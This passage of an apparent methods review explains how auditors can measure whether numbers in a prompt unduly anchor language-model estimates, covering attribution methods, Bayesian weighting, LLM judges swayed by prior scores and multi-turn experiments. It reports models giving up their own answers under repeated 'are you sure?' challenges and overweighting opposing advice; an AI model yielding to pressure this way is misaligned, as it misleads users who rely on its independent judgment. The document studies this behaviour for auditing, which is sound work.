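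Later methods reduce computation by approximating the full calculation. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses smaller models to approximate the effects of single deletions, and finds that the smallest are the least faithful to the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses deletions in advance to learn how much weight to give each attention head, then scores new contexts from attention alone. For closed models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a local model with 181 million parameters. An auditor can use any of these methods to shortlist numbers, but should then change those numbers in the original model's prompt, since their effect on the original model may differ from the approximation.

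### Finding interactions

A regression on single items can't represent how two negative words combine into praise in "never fails to impress". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such combinations with methods from error-correcting codes, which work because only a few combinations usually matter. For 100 items and combinations of up to five, the search takes about 20,000 runs.

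Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the team fit them to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts and read the interactions off the trees. On four datasets, this reproduced the model's outputs about 15 to 25% more faithfully than scores for single items did. The dataset closest to numerical estimation requires counting and adding figures in a paragraph.

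The method works less well when numbers matter only in combination, as when a valuation changes only if exactly one of two figures is present. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up extracting interactions from deep trees, but the auditor still has to run the language model just as many times.

### What a low score can mean

A number can receive a low influence score because the context repeats it, and the benchmarks for these methods may understate how often that happens. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that builds such a benchmark by masking one part of a page at a time and discarding ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. A number can also score low because another part of the prompt has a much larger effect.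 *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting the question itself disrupts the answer so much that the question can receive most of the measured influence, which is another reason to keep it in every prompt.

A passage may also score low because the model already knows the information in it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods' rankings of the same passages before and after training a model on some of the material. For Llama-3-8B, the rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. They count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. For an auditor looking for reference points, however, a low score is correct if the model would give the same valuation without the listing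 price in the prompt, because the valuation then doesn't depend on that text.

In a conversation, an attribution method may give the score to an intermediate step instead of the original source. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promised a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. The paper's method applies attribution again to the selected turns, working back until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. Used with the two best attention-based methods, it raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on one set of customer-service conversations. With ContextCite as the base method, each traced turn requires a new set of runs with parts of the conversation deleted.

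Those percentages measure how well a method's results match annotations of where the information in an answer came from. Other language models made most of these annotations. An irrelevant number can shift an estimate without supplying any of that information, so the annotations would probably omit it, and a method could lose points for finding it.

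## Telling undue influence from reasonable use of information

If the neighbour's figure raises the model's valuation by $70,000, the new valuation may be better than the old one. The neighbour might know that the roof is new, or what a similar house across the street sold for last month. Premise 4 of the auditor's argument, that the number gave the model no good reason to change its estimate, therefore needs a standard for how far an estimate should move, which usually comes from Bayes' rule.

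### How far an estimate should move

Suppose a model estimates some quantity at 100 before it reads anyone else's opinion, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Someone then reports 150, and reports from this source have errors with a standard deviation of 40. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate moves from 100 toward 150 by the fraction

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σᵣ²)

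Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the model's own errors, and σᵣ is that of the report's errors. The weight is 400 / (400 + 1,600), or 0.2, so the estimate should be 110. If the model's own errors had a larger standard deviation of 40, the weight would be 0.5 and the estimate 125. A number known to be random is like a report with unlimited error, so its weight should be zero.

The weight is the change in the estimate per unit change in the report, so an auditor can compare it directly with the anchoring index. The index was 0.47 in the invented test of the house prompt, which would be right if the neighbour's errors were about 6% larger than the model's own. If the model is typically off by $45,000 and neighbours by $90,000, the right weight is 0.2, and the neighbour's figure has more than twice the influence it should.

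A model can give a useful number too much weight and still estimate more accurately than if it had ignored the number, as long as the weight is less than twice the right one. In the valuation, the right weight of 0.2 lowers the standard deviation of the error from $45,000 to about $40,200. The standard deviation is back at $45,000 when the weight is 0.4, and at 0.47 it is about $48,600, so the model would have done slightly better without the neighbour.

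An auditor who has later sale prices can estimate how much weight the model should give the customer's figure. For each house, the auditor takes the model's median valuation from a prompt without the customer's figure and subtracts it from both the sale price and the customer's figure. Regressing the first difference on the second gives the weight that would have predicted the prices best. The auditor then compares this weight with the pull measured by changing the figure in the prompt. The spread of the model's repeated answers can't replace sale prices, because it measures consistency, not accuracy. The T-shirt recommendations had a standard deviation of $4.72, but their average could still have been more than $5 from the best price.

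The regression also handles shared errors, which the simple formula ignores. If the customer and the model both rely on the same flattering description, they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the customer's figure adds less. If the errors have standard deviations of 20 for the model and 40 for the customer, with a correlation of 0.5, the right weight on the customer's figure is zero, even though that figure is informative by itself.

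The right weight also depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a loan officer knows that the customer said 150 and moves the model's estimate of 110 another fifth of the way toward that figure. The result is 118, which counts the customer's figure twice, once in the model's estimate and once in the officer's adjustment. A bank that wants an independent valuation could therefore call any dependence on the customer's figure undue, however accurate its customers are.

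### The relevance objection

Without sale prices, an auditor can test the model on numbers that carry no information, which it should ignore. But people rarely mention a number for no reason. If a customer writes "600,000" next to a request for a valuation, a sensible reader assumes that the two are connected. Language models learn from text in which neighbouring figures often concern the same subject, so treating a nearby number as a hint may be a good general policy, even though it fails in laboratory tests.

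This objection is strong when the prompt doesn't explain where the number came from. Huang and colleagues counted 22 to 61% of questions as anchored, and the objection applies, for example, to the higher-or-lower questions among them. It applies even more when a user presses the model to revise, since the challenge itself suggests that the first answer was wrong. Cohen and Hage-Youssef say that the suggested price supplies a presupposed value and the authority behind it supplies presupposed credibility. A model could have reason to use both, unless something in the context undermines them.

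An experimenter can address the objection that the number may be useful information by stating in the prompt that it came from an unrelated random-number generator. Without this statement, an unexpected number might be relevant in some way the experimenter missed. If the model treats the statement as true, it has no reason to shift its estimate toward the number, so any remaining influence is undue.

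People may not reliably anchor on unrelated numbers either. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, cites a 2008 paper by Critcher and Gilovich that reported anchoring on numbers that happened to be nearby. A much larger replication of one of its studies found no effect. A model that ignores such numbers therefore isn't necessarily less biased than people.

At the other extreme, the number in the prompt may be the only information available. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge quantities and on quantities concerning invented commodities. For general knowledge, the median anchoring index was exactly zero in all six versions of the prompt. For the invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor. In half of the versions, Bose told the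 model that it was in a study of anchoring bias, which raised the index slightly.

Bose called the pattern mechanical in earlier drafts, but now considers it equally plausible that the model was rationally using its only evidence. The results fit the formula at both extremes. If the model knows the answer, σ₀ and the right weight on the anchor are both near zero, and if it knows nothing, σ₀ is huge and the right weight is close to 1. But a model that copied the anchor whenever it had no answer would produce nearly the same results. For 3 to 4% of the invented items, though, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, so it wasn't copying blindly.

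Telling weighing from copying requires questions on which the model has partial knowledge, and Bose has not yet tested any. An auditor could create them by giving the model more or less of a house description. If the extra detail cut the model's error from 40 to 20 to 10 while the report's error stayed at 40, the right weight on the report would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.06. A model that weighs evidence should show a similar gradual decline, while one that copies when unsure would switch abruptly from a weight near 1 to a weight near zero. Averaging over many houses could make that switch look gradual, so the auditor would have to examine the houses one by one.

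### The same number from two sources

Another way to test premise 4 is to keep the number the same and change only what the prompt says about it. *AnchorBench* (Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with a similar contrast between plausible and irrelevant anchors, which it introduces into the prompt by several routes. A plausible anchor might be evidence, so only movement toward an irrelevant one counts as bias without further argument. Jhang considers *AnchorBench* the earlier work closest to his own design, and goes further by using identical numbers in both conditions.

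For each of 50 factual questions, his prompts attributed the same wrong numbers to a random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". Source selectivity is the logarithmic anchoring index for the reliable source minus the index for the random-number generator.

Each index compares two prompts that differ only in the number, so any effect of the words "reliable reference source" by themselves cancels out. Jhang published his hypotheses and analysis rules on October 22, 2026, before collecting the main data. The six configurations below include Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the index for the reliable source is the sum of the other two columns.

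| Configuration | Index, random source | Index, reliable source | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
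| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | 0.00 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much as the Bayesian standard requires. On average, their estimates did not shift toward the random number, but moved a little under halfway toward the same number when it came from a reliable source.

Their small indices for random numbers would be weak evidence alone, because a model that knows the answers can score near zero even if anchors easily shift its estimates on questions it can't answer. In a screening round with ten other questions, GPT-6.1 Sol knew the answer in 80% of its unanchored estimates and Sonnet 5.5 in 70%. Jhang therefore treated GPT-6.1 Sol's anchoring results as descriptive. He kept formal tests of the random-source index for Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and did not find either index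 to be above zero. For Sonnet 5.5, the top of the interval is just under 0.10, the smallest index of interest he had set in advance, but he cautions that failing to find an effect does not show there is none.

The reliable-source condition makes the null result more convincing because it shows that the estimates could move on these same questions. Knowledge of the answers therefore can't fully explain why random numbers had no effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort barely moved for either source, so its null result lacks this support. It may have had the answers already, or it may have discounted a reference source that contradicted them, which would be reasonable because the source was always wrong.

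The screening figures also suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol changed some answers it would otherwise have gotten right. If it could answer 80% of the main questions correctly and had kept those answers, its average index could hardly have exceeded 0.2, even if it had fully adopted the prompt's number on the rest, but the average was 0.43. The main questions may have been harder than the ten in the screening round. If they weren't, the model sometimes changed a correct answer because the prompt described a wrong number as reliable. Whether that influence is undue depends on how much the model should rely on the prompt's description of a source, which the experiment doesn't settle.

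The intervals for Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 and its negative selectivity both include zero, so these results don't establish that the model adopts random numbers almost completely or prefers random sources to reliable ones. The high and low anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25, so if the model's answer to one question happened to be ten times as large with the high anchor as with the low one, that question's index would be 2.8. With one answer per prompt, a few extreme answers can dominate the average over 50 questions. Qwen3-8B's data are compatible with a strong pull toward the anchor, no pull, or answers that overshoot it. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is nearly as wide, so its average of 0.04 isn't good evidence that it resists anchoring.

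Jhang found a clearer contrast using labels instead of numbers. For 32 everyday decisions, the models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person described. Some prompts said that one option was the current arrangement or the preselected default, and explained that this had been assigned at random. Moving the label to the other option changed the estimate by less than 2 percentage points on average in all six configurations, although the intervals for Qwen3-8B extend to nearly 10 points. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances changed the estimate by more than 5 points in all six.

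Attributing a figure to a random-number generator may make the test obvious. An auditor of house valuations could instead attribute the $600,000, in separate prompts, to a surveyor who inspected the house last month, a neighbour who has never been inside, and a form filled in for a different address. The form makes the figure irrelevant without mentioning randomness. A model that weighs its sources should respond strongly to the surveyor's figure, weakly to the neighbour's, and not at all to the one on the form.

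### Problems with one right answer

We can rarely say exactly how reliable a neighbour is. But in some problems the prompt contains every probability needed, and Bayes' rule gives a single correct estimate. Suppose 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has a 50% chance of having the condition. When Jhang set out such numbers plainly, all six configurations, including Qwen3-8B, gave nearly exact answers.

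The smaller models did much worse when the same kind of problem was presented as a story. In a later experiment, Qwen3-8B's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 were off by 33 percentage points on average. Of its 32 answers, 14 were within 0.75 points of one of the three percentages in the story. The model seems to have relied on a number in the context instead of doing the calculation, and here the error is clear. In the same experiment, gpt-oss-120b made almost no errors.

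Some of the matches could still be coincidences, and reducing their number didn't improve the estimates. In a follow-up with four models, Jhang asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 13, which made it harder to repeat a percentage from the problem. Literal matches fell from 31% to under 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points. An auditor who only counted matches would have mistaken this for an improvement. On a separate set of problems, the average error was 0.8 points when the models were asked to work through the arithmetic, compared with 5.1 when they answered directly. These models could combine the numbers correctly, but often didn't when asked only for an estimate.

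### Confidence without correctness

The formula predicts that a number should influence a confident model less. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested this on six open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models were versions of Llama and Qwen that were either base, instruction-tuned or distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each of 50 factual questions came with nine possible answers. For example, one question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, presented either by itself or after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" (or 79).

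Owusu and Feldman measured confidence as the highest probability that a model gave to any answer when the prompt contained no anchor. They measured susceptibility as the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities with and without the slot machine's number. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, this distance was about 0.04 lower. The size of the model's initial error made no significant difference once the regression included confidence (p = 0.48), so the anchor shifted confidently wrong models about as much as confidently right ones. The main results held up when they expanded the set to 99 questions.

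The relationship was much stronger in the instruction-tuned models (−0.084) and the distilled ones (−0.066) than across the two base models, where it was close to zero (−0.012). Owusu and Feldman think the base models' confidence scales may not be comparable with each other. They support this with a separate regression for each model, but those regressions give every question its own intercept, and a model has only one confidence value per question. The intercepts absorb all the variation in confidence, so the regressions can't isolate its effect.

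The models rely on an outside number mainly when they are unsure, but this doesn't necessarily mean they weigh evidence properly, because part of this pattern follows from how scores become probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the slot machine's number always adds 1 to the score of the matching answer, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. This raises an answer that started at 50% to 73%, a total variation distance of 0.23, but raises one that started at 5% only to 12.5%, a distance of 0.075. The confident model therefore appears three times as resistant, even though the number changed the score by the same amount in both cases.

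Bayes' rule has the same form, because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before. Both sound reasoning about evidence and a mechanical preference for a recently seen number would therefore produce the decline in susceptibility. The size of the factor is what makes the influence undue. A slot machine is equally likely to stop on 79 whether or not Gandhi died at 79, so the factor should be 1 and the number should have no effect at any level of confidence. An auditor can check this by measuring changes in log-odds instead of probability. If those also shrink as confidence rises, something beyond the arithmetic is reducing the number's influence.

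Some of the measured susceptibility comes from changes that don't move the estimate toward the anchor. The base models' estimates moved toward the anchor on at least 92% of questions. For the instruction-tuned models, the share was 78 to 86% under high anchors but only 50 to 64% under low ones, which is not far from chance. High anchors also changed the probabilities more than low anchors did. Low anchors may have changed the tuned models' answers without moving them consistently in one direction, and neither a Bayesian weight nor a bias toward the anchor describes that well.

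Owusu and Feldman suggest a different defence of the models, based on theories that treat human anchoring as a sensible compromise between accuracy and mental effort. When a person starts from the anchor and stops adjusting early, the effort saved may outweigh the accuracy lost. Their experiment can't test whether this applies to models, because it measures the probabilities of fixed answers and doesn't let the models think for longer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* interprets the same findings as a failure of robustness rather than of factual knowledge.

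It is not very surprising that accuracy made no difference, because a model has no access to whether it is right and can use only its confidence to decide how much weight another number deserves. An overconfident model will therefore give too little weight to good information as well as bad. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 40, but it behaves as though they were 10. It will then give the report of 150 a weight of 0.06 when 0.5 would be right, and answer 103 when it should answer 125. An audit that used only irrelevant numbers, such as those from slot machines and random-number generators, would miss this problem and give the model an excellent score.

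## Earlier turns and the model's own previous answers

In a multi-turn conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the context for its next one. A neighbour's $600,000 can therefore affect the final valuation directly, because the figure is still in the transcript, and indirectly, because it already raised the first valuation. The total effect includes both, while the direct effect excludes anything that passes through the first valuation.

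Suppose K is the value that the model infers from the house description alone, U is the user's figure, and the model behaves as follows:

first answer = 0.5K + 0.5U

final answer = 0.4K + 0.5(first answer) + 0.1U

The direct effect of U is 0.1. Another 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 passes through the first answer, so the total effect is 0.35. If K is $450,000 and U is $600,000, the first answer is $525,000 and the final one is $502,500. An auditor can edit the history in several ways to test what effect a figure of $700,000 would have had, and each way measures a different effect.

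| Edit | User's figure | First answer | Final answer | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $525,000 | $502,500 | |
| Change the figure and rerun every turn | $700,000 | $575,000 | $537,500 | Total: +$35,000 |
| Change the figure but keep the old first answer | $700,000 | $525,000 | $512,500 | Direct: +$10,000 |
| Keep the figure but insert the first answer from the rerun | $600,000 | $575,000 | $527,500 | Indirect: +$25,000 |

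The third row's result is the easiest to get by accident. An auditor who takes a saved transcript, changes the user's figure and regenerates the last answer will measure 0.1, and may conclude that the user's figure hardly matters.

Regression on logs can also mislead an auditor who can't observe K. In this example, K equals twice the first answer minus U, so the final answer equals exactly 1.3 times the first answer minus 0.3U. Regressing the final answer on the first answer and the user's figure would therefore give a perfect fit and wrongly suggest that the model moves away from the user's figure. The weight on U is negative because, among conversations with the same first answer, a higher figure from the user means that the description implied a lower value. Random variation in the first answers would change these weights but wouldn't remove the bias.

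### Histories the model would not have written

To isolate the direct effect, the auditor has to pair a figure of $700,000 with a first answer of $525,000, although the model would have answered $575,000 on average. If the old answer also mentions "your neighbour's $600,000", the auditor has to rewrite it, and the model's earlier turn then contains words the model never produced.

Models can respond differently to an earlier answer depending on whether they wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models predict the next token with more certainty when they read their own earlier text than when they read another model's answer to the same question. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. An inserted first answer might therefore widen the spread of the final estimates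 simply because the model didn't write it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with fabricated earlier answers that contradicted their usual preferences. The models often went back to those preferences without identifying the text as foreign. If the same happens with prices, an auditor who inserts a first answer will underestimate how much a model's own first answer affects its later estimates.

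The auditor can instead sample the model's first answer rather than edit it. This means giving the model the $700,000 figure many times and keeping only the runs in which it answers about $525,000, so that the model has written all of its own messages. If first answers have a standard deviation of $40,000, roughly one run in twenty will land within $5,000 of that target, so 100 usable histories take a little over 2,000 runs. The selected runs may still be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may have written that neighbours tend to exaggerate, and that remark would also influence the final answer.

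### Judges that see an earlier score

Many companies use language models as judges to score other models' work, and a judge's earlier score often stays in the context when it scores a revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether the earlier score changes the next one. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judge models scored them from 0 to 5, and a score of 4.0 or more counted as acceptance.

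Each judge evaluated each text with no metadata, with a notice that the text was a revision, and with that notice plus an attempt number and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. The text was the same in all three conditions. With 100 calls at each of four temperatures, there were 192,000 attempted evaluations.

The table compares the third condition with the first. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

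| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
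| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Scores fell in seven of the eight models by more than the choice of texts would explain, though only barely in two of them. The effect averaged −0.05 for code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other kinds of text. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current judges may behave differently.

A closer test of GPT-4.1 complicates the reading of these shifts as ordinary anchoring on a low number. Kapetanovic and colleagues picked one creative-writing text with a strong effect and gave the model prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, with 100 calls for each. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.36 with the full metadata. Without metadata, the model assigned a 93% probability to "5" as the score's first digit and 7% to "4". With the full metadata, it put nearly all the probability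 on "4", and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9.

A prior score of 1.0 did not lower GPT-4.1's scores more than 3.9 did, as it should have if the model had been moving toward the prior score. All four prior scores are below 4.0, so a text that comes back as a revision with any of them must have failed the first time. The reference point may therefore be the implied earlier rejection, in which case the effect is closer to a presence effect than to a dose response.

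There are two reasons for caution. First, the published slopes cover only the first digit. That digit was nearly always 4 but the average was 4.36, so the model was also using decimals, which could have varied with the prior score. Second, the full metadata also included an attempt number, which could suggest failure even without a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that the design can't isolate the prior score, and that doing so would require a matched template containing an irrelevant number. An auditor could also include the attempt number and the score separately, and add prior scores above 4.0. If a prior score of 4.6 doesn't change the judgment, while 3.9 lowers it as much as 1.0 does, rejection is the better explanation.

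### A warning that removed the slope and kept the shift

GPT-4.1 seemed to react to rejection on one text, but on another, a summarization task, it seemed simply to anchor on the prior score. Its score on that task rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score. The four prior scores averaged 2.475, which is 1.77 below the 4.245 that the model gave without metadata. If the relationship is linear, anchoring should lower the score by 0.27 × 1.77, or about 0.48. The observed drop was 0.43, so no presence effect is needed to explain it.

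Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summarization text. Asking for step-by-step analysis of each criterion increased the drop in score from 0.43 to 0.63 and nearly doubled the slope, to 0.51. A warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata reduced the slope to almost exactly zero, but the score still fell by 0.46.

Even with the warning, the judge scored the text nearly half a point lower than it did when the prompt had no metadata. Without that comparison, an auditor would have missed the remaining effect, because the anchoring index would have dropped from about 0.27 to zero and the warning would have appeared to eliminate the anchoring.

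### When the earlier answer is a label

A second experiment used 441 marketing messages from a company's compliance system, which sorts them into three classes. People had labelled all the messages correctly, but an older classifier had got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it classified the 222 messages from scratch, and 23.0% when told only that this was a revision. It corrected 11.3% when the metadata included the old, wrong label.

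Kapetanovic and colleagues put a randomly assigned wrong label in the metadata for the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without metadata.

This experiment is better evidence about premise 2 than the scores are. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points and agreement with the assigned label rose by 7.3, so almost all of the new errors matched the label in the prompt. With three classes, every message has two possible wrong labels, and the new errors should have been split between them if the metadata had only made the model less reliable. An attempt number can't indicate a particular wrong label, so the label's content must have caused the shift.

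The warning also worked better here. Accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the metadata was present, although 7 of 163 correct answers still changed to the assigned label. Step-by-step analysis lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without metadata, and the wrong labels reduced it further to 62.6%. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either remedy in general and advise leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt.

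These influences may be justified. The judges had no information showing that the prior scores were random, and a real reviewer's low score would be some evidence about a text, though weaker evidence about a revised version.

### "Are you sure?"

The T-shirt study by Cohen and Hage-Youssef covers more than 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. It used eight suggested prices attributed to seven sources, from an intern to McKinsey. In one design, the first message included the suggestion. In the other, the model gave its own price before seeing the suggestion, which reverses the order in the house example, where the user's figure comes first and shapes the model's answer. The next message asked whether the model was sure, then stated the suggested price and its source. If the model did not accept the suggestion, up to four more messages repeated it in increasingly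 assertive terms.

The table shows how often Claude recommended exactly the suggested price, averaged over the sources.

| Suggested price | Suggestion in first message | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| $30 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| $52 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| $65 | 43.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
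| $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A suggestion of $100 in the first message raised Claude's average price by only $5.40, and Claude almost never recommended $100. After one challenge, it recommended exactly $100 in nearly two thirds of conversations. At the higher prices, most answers that didn't match the suggestion stayed within $2 of its original answer, and very few fell in between.

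GPT-5.4 Mini's results show that how a model ranks for susceptibility to suggestion can depend on timing. The prices suggested to it were scaled to its usual answer of about $58. A suggestion of $90 in the first message raised its average answer by $17.76, more than three times Claude's shift for the equivalent price. But it adopted the $90 exactly in only 0.8% of conversations after one challenge, and in 10.7% after five. GPT-5.4 Mini would therefore have ranked as more easily influenced than Claude in an audit that used only single messages, but as less easily influenced in one that measured exact adoption under challenge.

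The suggested price clearly matters, since Claude accepted $100 readily and never accepted $1,000. It also resisted $10, which is below the shirt's unit cost of $12, far more than it resisted $160. The difference between the two designs is harder to interpret because the challenge changes several things at once. It casts doubt on the first price, puts the suggestion closer to the final answer, and comes when the model's own price is already in the context. Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the difference to timing, but any of these changes could contribute.

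An auditor could separate the effect of doubt from the effect of the suggested number by testing three more versions of the second message. In the first, the auditor would ask only whether the model is sure. In the second, they would mention the intern's suggestion without questioning the first price, and in the third, they would replace the suggested price with a neutral string. If the model often changes its price when asked only whether it is sure, some of the movement in the original experiment is a response to doubt, and the suggested number only determines where the model ends up.

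The source of the suggestion also has a different effect after a challenge. When the $78 suggestion was part of the first message, it moved Claude's estimate by $8.46 if it came from McKinsey and by $5.17 if it came from the intern. After one challenge at that price, Claude adopted the suggestion at least 94.8% of the time for every source, which left little room for differences. At $100, adoption ranged from 43.2% for the intern to 89.6% for an unnamed "previous analysis". It was 78.8% for another language model, compared with 51.4% for an external consulting firm. That order is hard to explain as Claude weighing each source by its credibility.

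Later challenges succeeded more often than the first. If each of five challenges had the same independent 12.6% chance of success, about 49% of conversations would end at $160, but 83.4% did. The later challenges were more insistent, but from the second onward the transcript also contained the model's own replies to the suggestion. The $160 could therefore again influence the model's answer both directly and through what the model had written.

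### Showing and hiding the first answer

Claude could see its first price in every T-shirt conversation, so those conversations can't show whether seeing it made Claude more or less willing to abandon it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared visible and hidden first answers for two-way choices. They asked models such as Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. A second message then either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and gave advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The version since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* also reports the two biases named in that title.

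Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. A visible earlier answer is therefore itself a reference point, and an auditor who tested the advice only with that answer visible would have found less than half of the advice's effect.

One possible explanation is that the model simply copies its earlier answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. So it wasn't copying blindly, but the question was very easy, and the model may still copy when it is unsure.

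Another test bears directly on premise 2. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The same letter in the same place had no measurable effect unless the prompt presented it as Gemma's own answer. This is also a reason to consider the influence undue, because a similar model's answer should carry roughly as much information about a city's latitude.

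Opposing advice had too much influence, judged by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's shifts after opposing advice were on average 2.58 times as large as they should have been. A shift of that size would take the confidence in this example down to 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount, 1.1 times the correct shift.

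This study measured choices and confidence levels, so the same proportions may not hold for a free estimate of a price. But the design transfers easily. An auditor can run the second turn of a valuation with the first answer visible, with the same answer attributed to another model, and with a neutral string in its place. The gap between the first two versions shows how much the second estimate depends on the answer being the model's own, and the gap between the last two shows how much the number affects the estimate when it is attributed to another model.

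Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models for their confidence over five turns of one conversation, and compared this with asking the same question in five fresh conversations with no earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the conversation and by 0.4 over the fresh repeats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The conversations covered only 15 questions per model. They also included follow-up messages that the fresh repeats lacked, including one asking what the model was least confident about, so Claude's drop could come from those messages as easily as from rereading its own answers.

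### Histories made of actions

An AI agent that searches for information creates much of its own context, because its queries and clicks determine what it reads next. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models invented questions and swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of search results. One document supported the right answer and the other a wrong one. In the nine models with a clear effect, putting the misleading document first made them adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt contained all the evidence from the start, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

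These were choices between named candidates, not numerical estimates, and the two settings differed in more than the search, since the static prompts gave full texts instead of snippets and shuffled the remaining documents. Still, the result is a reason not to test an agent by pasting its documents into one long prompt. If a listing price at the top of the search results influences which comparable sales an agent opens, changing that price in the saved transcript will miss the effect, just as changing the user's figure while keeping the old first answer does. The auditor has to change the price in the search results and let the agent search again.

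## Tracing the number inside the model

Changing the neighbour's figure and rerunning the prompt can show that the valuation depends on the figure, but not how. An auditor who has the model's weights can try to trace the figure's effect inside the model. This matters most for premise 2, because the auditor may be able to use activation patching to determine whether an internal state represents the value $600,000 or only the fact that somebody disagrees.

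### Copying activations from one run into another

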